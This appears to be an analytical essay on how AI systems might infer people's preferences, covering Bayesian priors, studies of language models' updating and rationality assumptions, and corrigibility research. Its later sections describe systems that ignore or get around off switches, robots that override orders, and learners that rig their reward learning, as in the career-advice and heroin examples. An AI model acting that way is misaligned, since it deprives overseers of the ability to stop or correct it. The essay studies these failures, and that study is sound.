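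A system that learns from such conversations has to allow for its own influence. Suppose it talks to the shopper about heart disease and then asks what she would rather eat. She will say "salad" with probability 0.95 if she is the tempted salad lover and 0.8 if she prefers doughnuts. If she says "salad", the odds that she prefers doughnuts fall from 2 to 2 × 0.8/0.95, or about 1.7. If the system assumed that a doughnut lover would say "salad" only 10 per cent of the time, as she might if asked neutrally, it would calculate odds of nearly 5 to 1 that the shopper prefers salad. The system also cannot tell from her answer whether the talk revealed a preference she already had or gave her a new one.

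### Instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies that build AI systems need some policy on this question. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced changes to its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and values so that the models can act well when instructions don't cover a situation. It treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the new guidance also covers how models should use context such as past chats and memories.

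Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases the user did not foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

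If the shopper ordered a doughnut on Wednesday, such a system could remind her of Sunday's plan and would then order the doughnut if she still wanted it. This protects her when the system is confident but wrong about her, though she will regret some lunches. OpenAI admits that the models this policy is written for "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. A difficult case would arise if the shopper told the system on Sunday to refuse any doughnut she ordered on Wednesday, and then ordered one. Both instructions would be clear, and the system would have to choose which to obey.

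## Can language models supply the prior?

A system that takes the shopper's order still has to guess at things she never mentions. If her usual counter is closed, the system needs some idea of why people buy doughnuts and what they would accept instead. Programmers have found such background knowledge very hard to write down, but a language model may pick it up from text. It learns by predicting the next words in an enormous collection of human writing. Much of that writing, including novels, advice columns and court reports, explains people's actions with reasons the writers expected readers to accept.

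A model that predicts such text well should explain twenty doughnuts by taste, habit, price or weakness of will. It is unlikely to suggest that the shopper wants nothing, or that she hates doughnuts and buys them by mistake every day, because people rarely write such things about shoppers. On this argument, the text already contains the assumptions that people share when they judge each other, so nobody has to list them.

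However, a Bayesian observer must also update its prior, and this ability needs a separate test. The observer who saw the gym bag gave a probability of 0.2 to the shopper preferring doughnuts, and should have reached 0.46 after one purchase. A language model might start from a sensible 0.2 and stay there whatever she bought. It might also start from a poor prior and update it correctly, in which case observing more lunches would correct the error.

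### Booking flights for strangers

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests updating with a flight-booking game based on the one Lin and colleagues used. In each of five rounds, the model is given three flights, recommends one to a simulated user, and is then told which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 is a strong preference for low values, and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, leaving out the one whose weights are all 0.

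The standard of comparison is a program called the Bayesian assistant, which starts by giving all 624 users equal probability. After each round, it drops every user who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then recommends the flight that is best according to the remaining users' average weights.

Suppose two flights differ only in price and duration, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The cheap flight has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9, and the fast one has a price of 0.7 and a duration of 0.1. A user with weights of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration scores the cheap flight at −0.2 − 0.45 = −0.65 and the fast one at −0.7 − 0.05 = −0.75, so they take the cheap one. If both weights were −1, the scores would be −1.1 and −0.8, and the user would take the fast one. So when a user takes the cheap flight, the assistant can rule out that they mind price and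 duration equally.

Qiu and colleagues measured how often each recommender picked the right flight in 100 new sets of three flights. They also had 720 people act as the assistant for 48 of the simulated users.

| Recommender | Correct after one round (%) | Correct after five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
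| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on the true answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on the assistant's guesses | 57 | 76 |
| Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models without special training learned little after the first round. Gemma did no better after thirty rounds than after five, and asking it to reason step by step did not help. Some of the difficulty was in using beliefs about the user to choose a flight, rather than in forming those beliefs. When Qiu and colleagues told Gemma what the Bayesian assistant had concluded about the user, it still recommended the right flight only 38 per cent of the time. When they asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and used a formula to choose the flight from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37 to 48 per cent.

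Training on 6,240 recorded games greatly improved the results. Gemma learned more from the assistant's guesses than from the true answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. The true answer in an early round often depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed, so a model cannot learn to infer it from the evidence, whereas the evidence always supports the assistant's guess. The errors themselves did not help, since Gemma reached only 45 per cent after training on true answers with random errors mixed in.

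The training also transferred to other tasks. In three small models trained only on flights, accuracy at recommending hotels rose from 36–41 per cent to 59–66 per cent. In a shopping task with real products, it rose from 43–59 per cent to 69–73 per cent, compared with 81–84 per cent for models trained on shopping. The shopping result is more impressive because the products came with ordinary written descriptions, whereas the hotels had the same mathematical structure as the flights.

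Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 real people to state their preferences and then choose flights. The untrained models had a useful prior for this group. They predicted its choices well from the start, but they hardly revised the prior and again failed to improve. Gemma was right about 60 per cent of the time for simulated users whose preferences matched those the participants had stated, compared with 37 per cent for all 624 simulated users. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, mention that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, which is a good guess about most travellers but a poor one about those with unusual preferences.

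With real people, the models trained on the assistant's guesses did better than the assistant. The assistant permanently rules out a set of preferences after one choice that conflicts with it, and people's choices do not always match what they say they want.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, when most models did not yet routinely reason at length before answering. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared eight reasoning models with people in a game where players gather evidence and then commit to an answer. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from gathering the wrong evidence by only 3.0. A reasoning model might therefore draw the right conclusion from the shopper's purchases and still ask her unhelpful questions.

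Some models may also infer more about people than the flight game suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, language models were shown a learner's poor route through a network and had to reveal one connection that would help. Most language models' choices best matched those of a Bayesian model that infers which connections the learner does not know about. But prompts that encouraged this kind of inference did not reliably improve later teaching.

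A model can also be designed to update. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a program that reads a few examples of someone's preferences before it scores new answers. The training penalises confidence that is far from a flat prior, and the penalty shrinks as the examples accumulate. With the penalty at full strength and N examples, the ideal confidence in the preferred answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 67 per cent for one example and 94 per cent for sixteen. More examples raised the program's accuracy on a standard test from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent. Hong and colleagues used a flat prior because the data for an informed prior are hard to collect, and they suggest that simulated personas might provide a better one.

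### Beliefs inside the model

A language model that recommends the right flight may have formed the right belief about the user or used a shortcut. An observer would have only behaviour to go on with a person, but researchers can also examine and change a model's internal calculations.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) did this with the versions of Gemma from the flight game. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses made the same recommendation as the assistant 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the version trained on true answers. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to the assistant's last choice, compared with 48 and 26 per cent for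 the version trained on true answers.

Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted simple formulas, called probes, to recover the assistant's beliefs about the user from these numbers. In both trained versions, the beliefs became readable in the middle layers, from about layer 15 to layer 25 of 42. The recovered beliefs were closer to the assistant's actual beliefs in the version trained on the assistant's guesses. The probes recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

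A belief that a probe can read may still have no effect on the recommendation. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the model's internal numbers from 500 games in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. They mixed this average into the model's calculations during other games and checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied a different choice and stayed the same otherwise. It did so 77 per cent of the time in the version trained on the assistant's guesses, and 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, in the version trained on true answers. Injecting random numbers of the same size had hardly any effect.

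Swapping beliefs between the two versions moved both to 61 per cent. Better beliefs helped the version trained on true answers, but did not bring it level with the version trained on guesses. In another test, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the exact formula to choose the flight from the beliefs extracted by the probes. Agreement with the assistant rose by 2 percentage points for the version trained on guesses and by 9 points for the version trained on true answers, which contained useful information that it was not using.

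These results support the view that a language model can learn something like Bayesian updating, rather than just reproduce its outputs, though the match is imperfect. Changing a single layer at a single word had no effect, and beliefs could still be read from the upper layers even though changing them there had no effect either.

The flight game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that people sometimes choose against their own preferences. Its simulated users always pick what is best for them, and the Bayesian assistant is built to assume this. A model that copied the assistant perfectly would infer from the shopper's doughnuts that she prefers doughnuts, because it would have learned to treat every choice as free of error.

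### Turning reasons into a prior

People who hear that a student chose Brown University over Penn State might guess that she wanted small classes, but they would not guess that she wanted a university near the start of the alphabet, although her choice fits both explanations equally well. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use this example in *From Weights to Words* to show that a standard preference-learning program lacks people's sense of which reasons are plausible. It describes each option by thousands of numbers and starts by treating every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

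Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that language models have learned which reasons are plausible, but use this knowledge only when they explain a choice in words. When training adjusts a model's weights directly, nothing keeps the result close to what people would consider reasonable. They cite a model that recommended that AI enslave humanity after other researchers had trained it to write insecure code.

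Their method carries the knowledge from words to weights in five steps:

1. Pick pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Ask a language model for reasons to choose each option.
3. Have a language model group the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films.
4. Have a language model judge which of two options ranks higher on each dimension, and turn many such judgements into scores.
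5. Find the direction in the numerical description of the options that best predicts each set of scores.

The program then learns a person's preferences only along these directions. In the experiments, each option's description consisted of 4,096 numbers, and each person made twenty choices. Twenty choices can provide a good deal of information about ten weights, but not enough to determine 4,096.

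Wojtowicz and colleagues published their hypotheses and tests before running two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. For participants who only made choices, the researchers compared the program's accuracy using the ten named dimensions with its accuracy using ten random directions. Other participants also saw a written description of what the program had inferred from each choice and could correct it. Some could keep or remove each inference, and others could change it on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

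| Change in the program | Accuracy on dilemmas (percentage points) | Accuracy on films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions in place of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the option to keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (no reliable effect) |
| Adding the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The two lower rows show modest gains over the named dimensions alone. The reliable gains were 0.39 and 0.17 on dilemmas and 0.24 on films, measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two programs.

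Principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the ten directions along which the options vary most, is a harder baseline to beat than random directions. The named dimensions predicted better than this method on dilemmas, but only about equally well on films. For films, much of the gain may therefore come from concentrating on the main differences between options, which a program can find without any knowledge of people. The names are still useful for films, because a viewer can correct "emotional depth" much more easily than an unnamed list of numbers.

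Participants consistently preferred the descriptions of themselves that drew on their corrections. In the film experiment, people who could keep or remove inferences rated these descriptions 1.07 points higher on a six-point scale, although the corrections had not improved the predictions. A person's agreement with a description is therefore weak evidence that it will predict what they choose.

The ten dimensions are a very strict prior because they assign zero probability to every preference outside them. Suppose a language model proposes sweetness, healthiness, price and speed for lunches. If the shopper goes to her counter because her cousin works there, the program cannot learn this, however many lunches it observes. It will attribute her visits to whichever of the four dimensions happens to fit.

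### How rational do language models expect people to be?

A prior over preferences is of little use without a sound idea of how preferences lead to choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict the choices people had made in 9,831 pairs of gambles. They compared both the predictions and the actual choices with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

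When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94. People's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. Stronger models tended to predict more rational behaviour. Predictions made without step-by-step reasoning were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys were closer to humans' actual choices than its predictions for humans were.

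A system that overestimates how rational people are can misjudge what they want. Suppose the shopper pays £30 to insure a £200 phone that she has a 5 per cent chance of losing. Someone who maximises expected value would pay this only if losing the phone were at least as bad for her as losing £30/0.05 = £600. A system that assumes she reasons this way will conclude that the phone is worth at least £600 to her and might spend £400 of her money to recover it, when she may have bought the insurance only to stop worrying about a small risk.

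Liu and colleagues also had the models rank the 47 choices from the study by Jern and colleagues by how strongly each one indicated what the chooser liked. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 when the items were sweets and at 0.87 when they were electric shocks, which people find harder to reason about. For the shocks, the model's ranking was closer to the human ranking than to the ranking from any rational formula, so the model may have used some of the same shortcuts as people.

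The two findings fit together, because people also overestimate each other's rationality. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn this assumption from text, since editing removes many of the mistakes that writers make. If so, a language model predicts what human judges would say about the shopper well, but predicts her behaviour less well. The model is also likely to share any mistake the judges have in common, so its agreement with them should not count as independent support.

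Somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made a similar error in a guessing game (The Daily Star, *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*). Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of each other would all pick 0, but real people usually pick much higher numbers. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models expected too much logic from both first-year students and experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart".

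Research on the models of 2026 mostly concerns how they make their own choices. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that newer models are more risk-neutral, and suggests that they have become better at applying a simple expected-value rule. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that as models become more advanced, their answers become more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often more rational in tasks about beliefs.

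In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between standard and premium versions of everyday products. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the purchase was described as a treat as when it was described as practical. People shift in the same direction, in theory because they care more about quality and less about price when they treat themselves. But only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description showed both of these changes. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were not reliably more human-like.

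This evidence doesn't show what the newest models predict about people. A model that chooses by expected value could still predict that most people don't. But designers have good reason to be careful about predicting people's choices by asking a model what it would choose. A model can make similar choices to people while weighing the options differently, and the similarity may then disappear when prices or circumstances change.

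### Whose values are in the text?

People who write a lot in English supply far more of the text that language models learn from than people who write little or use a language with few speakers online. A prior learned from this text will therefore reflect some people's idea of a plausible reason more than others'.

The evidence that models' priors suit real people also comes from a narrow group. All 500 travellers in the study by Qiu and colleagues had English as their main language, and 56 per cent were from the United States or the United Kingdom. Their preference for cheap flights matched the models' guesses, but the study did not compare countries, so it does not show how well those guesses would suit travellers in Jakarta or Lima. Liu and colleagues added demographic profiles to their descriptions of the person choosing between gambles. The models still predicted highly rational choices,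 so the profiles did not correct the error.

Joan Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians suggests how an uneven mixture of text could matter. In the earlier example, two observers put the chance that circumstances had dictated the shopper's lunch at 10 and 60 per cent. After one doughnut, they were 81 and 60 per cent sure that she preferred doughnuts. Suppose four-fifths of a model's text comes from people who think like the first observer, and the model averages the two initial estimates in that proportion. It would put the chance that circumstances had dictated her lunch at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 per cent, and would give a 75 per cent probability that she preferred doughnuts. This is much closer to the majority's conclusion. The model would apply the same average to everyone unless it had learned to tell from the context which view fits.

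A model's prior depends on more than the text it learned from. Qiu and colleagues asked two of Google's models about a traveller's preferences before the traveller had made any choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers favoured cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2 9B mostly answered "no preference", though its answers showed a moderate preference for fewer stops. Gemma's answers may not match the prior it used for its recommendations, but the contrast shows that models that learn from human writing can have different priors.

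After a model has learned from general text, its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Hong and colleagues started from models without this further training because it can bias a model's estimates of what people prefer. A company's choice of raters and instructions may therefore affect what its model infers about the shopper's preferences. Users cannot easily separate this influence from that of the general text.

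The named dimensions used by Wojtowicz and colleagues make some of this visible. For moral dilemmas, their list included moral integrity, social harmony, tradition, efficiency and privacy. A reader can inspect the list and argue that something is missing, such as duties to one's parents. But Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may carry over the biases of the model that proposed them, and they did not check the lists against an independent classification of values. Participants could correct the program's description of them on a given dimension, but they could not add a dimension.

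### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A language model supplies a very large set of normative assumptions that nobody has stated, rather than the small set Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for, which people could state and examine. These assumptions are enough to rule out the degenerate decompositions, which no sensible account of a shopper would include, without a programmer having to define "reasonable". Philosophers' principles of charity had the same aim, but a model can apply something like them to a particular person in a particular shop.

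The model's help is more doubtful in disputed cases. If a system uses a language model to judge whether the shopper's doughnut was a lapse, the answer will depend on what people have written about sugar, willpower and health, and on how the developers trained the model to discuss them. The answer is still a normative assumption, but it looks like information about her. It is also harder to find and remove than an explicit rule in the code, such as "count every doughnut as a mistake".

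Asking the model for its reasons only partly helps, because those reasons may not be what produced its answer. Gemma's stated beliefs about travellers agreed with its direct recommendations less than half the time before training, and about four-fifths of the time after training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses.

Naming the dimensions of a choice also does not show whether the choice was a mistake. The program that Wojtowicz and colleagues used assumes noisily rational choice, so if the shopper regularly gives in to the smell of frying, it will infer that she values whatever the doughnut offers. She could correct this on the five-step scale, but her correction would probably differ between Sunday and Wednesday.

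The wording of the question also matters. The film experiment asked people, "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" Someone who fills a watch list with serious films and then streams comedies would probably answer differently if asked which films they would like to have seen by the end of the year. Asking about "right now" gives priority to what people want in the moment over what they planned. A designer could reverse that priority by changing those two words, without altering the language model or its prior.

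## What happens when the prior over values is wrong?

A prior can come from a language model or a programmer, and either way some of it will be wrong. If it gives the person's true preferences too low a probability, further evidence corrects the error, often quickly. But further evidence can make the system more confident of something false if the prior gives the true preferences a probability of zero, if the system has no way to describe something the person cares about, or if it is wrong about how preferences show up in what people do and say.

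### How many choices overturn a bad prior

Suppose a system serves lunch at a company where almost everyone prefers salad, and it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the shopper does too. In fact she prefers doughnuts by 2 units. If β is 1, each doughnut she buys multiplies the odds in favour of doughnuts by e², or about 7.4, and each salad divides them by the same number. Only the surplus of doughnuts over salads matters, and the surplus needed to overturn the prior is

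n = ln(odds against) / 2β

| Starting odds against doughnuts | Surplus needed if the system takes β to be 1 | If it takes β to be 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 3 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 7 | 70 |
| Doughnuts have probability zero | never | never |

She buys a salad now and then, so a surplus of seven takes about nine lunches, and so even a prior that is wrong by a factor of a million does little harm here. A wrong β does more harm, because a system that models her choices as nearly random needs about 30 lunches to overcome odds of 99 to 1, instead of four.

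Programmers usually give a hypothesis zero probability by accident, because nobody thought of it, as when the observers in the earlier example never considered a difference of 4 units.

These counts also assume that her choices separate the two tastes well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when an action is best under two different goals, seeing it once cannot make an observer certain of the true goal, however rational the person is. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that she likes doughnuts and muffins equally. A perfectly rational doughnut lover always buys the doughnut, and someone who likes both equally buys it half the time, so each doughnut she buys only doubles the odds that she prefers doughnuts. Overturning odds of 99 to 1 against that preference then takes seven doughnuts instead of three.

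### People with unusual tastes

A prior can describe a population perfectly and still serve some of its members badly. If 99 customers in 100 prefer salad and one prefers doughnuts, odds of 99 to 1 in favour of salad are exactly right for a new customer, but most of the mistakes affect the one who prefers doughnuts. She has to choose doughnuts several times before the system infers her preference, while the others get what they want from the first day.

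A person can correct a system's wrong prior about her lunch preferences because she chooses lunch every day. People choose a surgeon or plan a funeral much less often, so the prior may determine what a system recommends to them. If the system orders her lunch from the start and never lets her choose, it has no choices to learn from, and its mistake can last for years.

A hierarchical prior reduces this problem by learning how much people differ. Suppose the system has estimated the doughnut's advantage for many customers, with an average of +1 unit, and each estimate has an error variance of 1. If the estimates have a variance of 5, errors account for 1 and real differences between people for the other 4. The system then combines the shopper's own record with the average:

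estimate = w × (her own record) + (1 − w) × (population average)

where w = (variance between people) / (variance between people + error variance).

Suppose her own record suggests −3, a strong preference for salad. If the variance between people is 4, w is 0.8 and the estimate is −2.2, so the system brings her salad. If the variance were only 0.25, w would be 0.2 and the estimate +0.2, so the system would attribute most of her record to chance and bring her a doughnut.

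This calculation assumes that tastes follow a bell curve, which gives very unusual people almost no probability if most people are alike. The Dirichlet process prior that Katupilla and Lakshminath used gives them more. It assigns a fixed weight α to a new type and a weight of 1 to each person already sorted. With their α of 5 and 10,000 earlier customers, the chance that the next one belongs to a new type is 5/10,005, or about 1 in 2,000. A few clear choices by that customer can outweigh this low prior probability.

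A hierarchical prior still depends on whose records it was learned from, just as a language model's prior depends on who wrote its training text. It also cannot distinguish a common preference from a common weakness. If half the company buys doughnuts only because the smell of frying tempts them, the system will learn that doughnuts are popular and apply that to the next customer.

### Something the system cannot describe

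Suppose the system describes lunches only by sweetness and price. On scales from 1 to 3, salad scores 1 on both, soup 2 and the doughnut 3. On cold days the shopper orders soup because it is warm. No weights for sweetness and price can make soup the best of the three, because its weighted total is always halfway between the other two. The system would have to treat her order as a mistake, and might bring her something else.

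In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders. At each step, a noisily rational person who knows her own preferences orders one of ten actions. The robot uses her orders so far to estimate how much she cares about each feature of the actions, then takes the action it estimates is best, even if she ordered a different one. Milli and colleagues compared this robot's reward with that of a robot that always obeys.

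With the right list of features, the disobedient robot earned more than the obedient one because it learned to catch the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its average estimate of the person's preferences never does worse in expectation than an obedient one, provided its model is correct. They also proved that the robot should obey every order only if the person never makes mistakes.

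When the list left out features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes earned less than it would have by simply obeying. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to, because the extra features gave it more ways to make sense of an order, but it still ended up with the full advantage over simply obeying. Leaving out a feature the person cared about therefore did more harm than including an irrelevant one, which is a reason to be careful with simplicity priors over preferences.

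Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. It uses a robot that ignores the prior and picks the preferences that best fit the orders. Such a robot should almost always agree with its first order, because some set of preferences nearly always makes a single order look right. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have made the same choice based on each order alone. If it often disagrees, its list of features is probably too short, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

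Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a fault that this test misses, in which a system fails to distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. For example, the shopper might always pick a fresh doughnut, while the system records only "doughnut". It predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but then keeps bringing her stale doughnuts.

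### A system that ignores the off switch

Carey's main examples concern systems that don't stop when told to. In the basic game, a system can take a safe option worth 1 unit to a person, or a risky one. The risky option is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The person knows which group she is in and gives the system orders. But in 10 per cent of cases a programmer got a sign wrong, so the system values the risky option at 2 or 54.

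Both numbers are greater than 1, so a faulty system takes the risky option whatever the person orders and whatever it has learned about her. She loses 50 units in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2, she loses on average however well she chooses her orders.

An off switch that can be pressed after the system chooses, but before the choice takes effect, doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it. The system calculates that stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth 2 or 54, so it continues. If programmers hard-code the system to stop when the switch is pressed, she can order the safe option and press the switch if the system disobeys. This approach is worth 0.9 units on average, but it works only until the system finds a way around the switch. Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a system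 that works correctly shuts down unnecessarily. If the reward equals what the system would otherwise expect to gain, the system still avoids the switch whenever doing so benefits it even slightly.

He notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. To adapt his numbers, suppose the signs are correct but the system starts with odds of a million to one against the risky option harming the person, and she orders it to stop. If the system assumes that people choose at random 1 per cent of the time, a stop order is 199 times more probable from someone who would be harmed. The odds are still about 5,000 to 1 that she is safe, so the system carries on. It would have stopped if the prior had put the chance of harm at 1 in 5,000 or more.

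### Does uncertainty keep a system open to correction?

The standard reply is that a system should start out unsure what people want, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as information about their preferences. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or show the plan to a person who may veto it. If the person never errs, the robot can't lose by showing her the plan, because she vetoes it only when it is bad for her. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her, it strictly prefers to show her.

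Suppose a plan is worth +2 or −2 units to the shopper, and the system gives probability p to +2. Acting at once is worth 4p − 2. If she never errs, waiting for her decision is worth 2p, which is at least as much. If she is noisily rational with β at 1, she judges the plan correctly 88 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth about 2p − 0.24. Waiting then beats acting only while p is below 0.88, so in this game the system acts without waiting for her once its confidence in the plan exceeds her accuracy.

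A system should sometimes act without deferring to the person it serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But acting without deferring is dangerous if the system's confidence comes from a bad prior. A system that starts 99 per cent sure that a shopper wants salad will order it without asking her, even if she wants something else.

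Starting with more uncertainty helps, within limits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are only partly rational, a system will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about their preferences. The proof assumes that the person and the system both know the prior, which the paper considers unlikely in practice.

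After observing enough lunches, a system that considers only sweetness and price will also have no uncertainty left about their weights, and will treat any complaint about cold food as error. Uncertainty among a set of hypotheses gives no protection if the set leaves out the true one. Carey concludes that the system would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which is far too much to compute. He prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong.

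### Why a prior over preferences is not enough

All these systems also need a rule for turning behaviour into evidence. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that this rule, which he calls a bridging law, contains almost the entire problem.

Two systems with the same prior over the shopper's preferences can draw different conclusions from the same lunch, as the two observers did because they disagreed about how often circumstances dictate what people buy. Armstrong therefore wants a joint prior, which gives a probability to each combination of a reward function and a policy.

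Suppose both systems assign equal probability to her preferring doughnuts by 2 units and her preferring salad by 2 units. One models everyone as noisily rational, so its joint prior gives "prefers salad, buys doughnuts" a probability of 6 per cent. The other models salad lovers as a group as giving in and buying a doughnut half the time, so it gives that combination 25 per cent. The systems have the same prior over preferences but different models of how preferences relate to behaviour.

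A true bridging law might be that people are biased and have an imperfect idea of their own reward function. Armstrong accepts this but finds it far too vague to calculate with, because it doesn't specify how their idea is imperfect, which biases they have, or whether someone still counts as the same person after brain surgery. Filling in those details requires the normative assumptions that simplicity could not supply, so starting with a prior over preferences doesn't avoid the earlier problem.

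### Steering the evidence

A system that acts while it learns can also choose which evidence it gets. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 units of reward, and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". To maximise reward, the child asks the mother, even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 unit, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change what it can expect to learn.

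The shopper's changing answers also let a system choose which answer it gets. On Sunday she would say she wants salad, and on Wednesday a doughnut. If the system can fetch salad more easily and counts whichever answer it gets as her true preference, it will ask on Sunday.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple programs on the career example, using a small grid where each step reduced the score by 0.1. When the parents disagreed, the program went to ask the mother, though it could already predict her answer, and scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have got by going straight to the money. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided asking either of them, stayed officially undecided and took the money. Its nominal score was 4.9, but its score by the correct standard was −0.1.

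A learner can still manipulate what it learns even if it can't shift the average. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals. The probability that its goal will be "white wins" is still one half, but its goal is now for its own side to lose, which is much easier. To rule this out, the learning process must depend only on facts the system can't influence. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, and show how to build one from any other by telling the system to serve the preferences the person would have reported if nobody had switched it on.

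In their experiments, this meant treating the mother's answer as correct. Someone had to decide that, just as someone would have to choose between the shopper's Sunday and Wednesday answers. They also warn that a learning process people can correct while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

Armstrong's post on updating returns to the heroin example. A system that assumes people know what they want and are noisily rational could give someone heroin and count their request for more as evidence that they like it. Because heroin is easy to supply, the system would rate this plan very highly.

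Rohin Shah objected in the comments that a proper Bayesian system would not deliberately steer its own beliefs this way. Its present belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, so it can't plan to become more convinced that people love heroin. Steering requires a simple estimator with a fixed rule and a separate, more capable actor that has learned to fool it. A unified system might still misread people and act on the mistake. Armstrong answered that if the system can already predict that the person will ask for more heroin, it will believe from the start that heroin satisfies their preferences, so it will have no reason to rig its estimate.

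Shah seems right that steering and misreading are different faults, and they need different remedies. Fixing in advance which answer counts removes the incentive to steer, but it doesn't help a system that misreads the request by mistake. That system needs a better joint prior.

### Preferences that change

The discussion so far has assumed that the person's preferences stay the same. If the shopper's tastes change after twenty doughnuts, a system that assumed fixed tastes and began by treating both preferences as equally likely will have to see 21 salad choices before it rates a preference for salad as more likely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues more generally that systems tied to a user's past preferences become steadily worse aligned as the person and society change.

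The system can allow for change by assuming a small chance each day that her tastes switch. If that chance is 1 per cent, the system never starts a day more than 99 per cent confident of her current taste, and three salads in a row are enough to reverse its conclusion. But it may then mistake three days of dieting for a new taste. The prior must therefore also specify how often tastes change.

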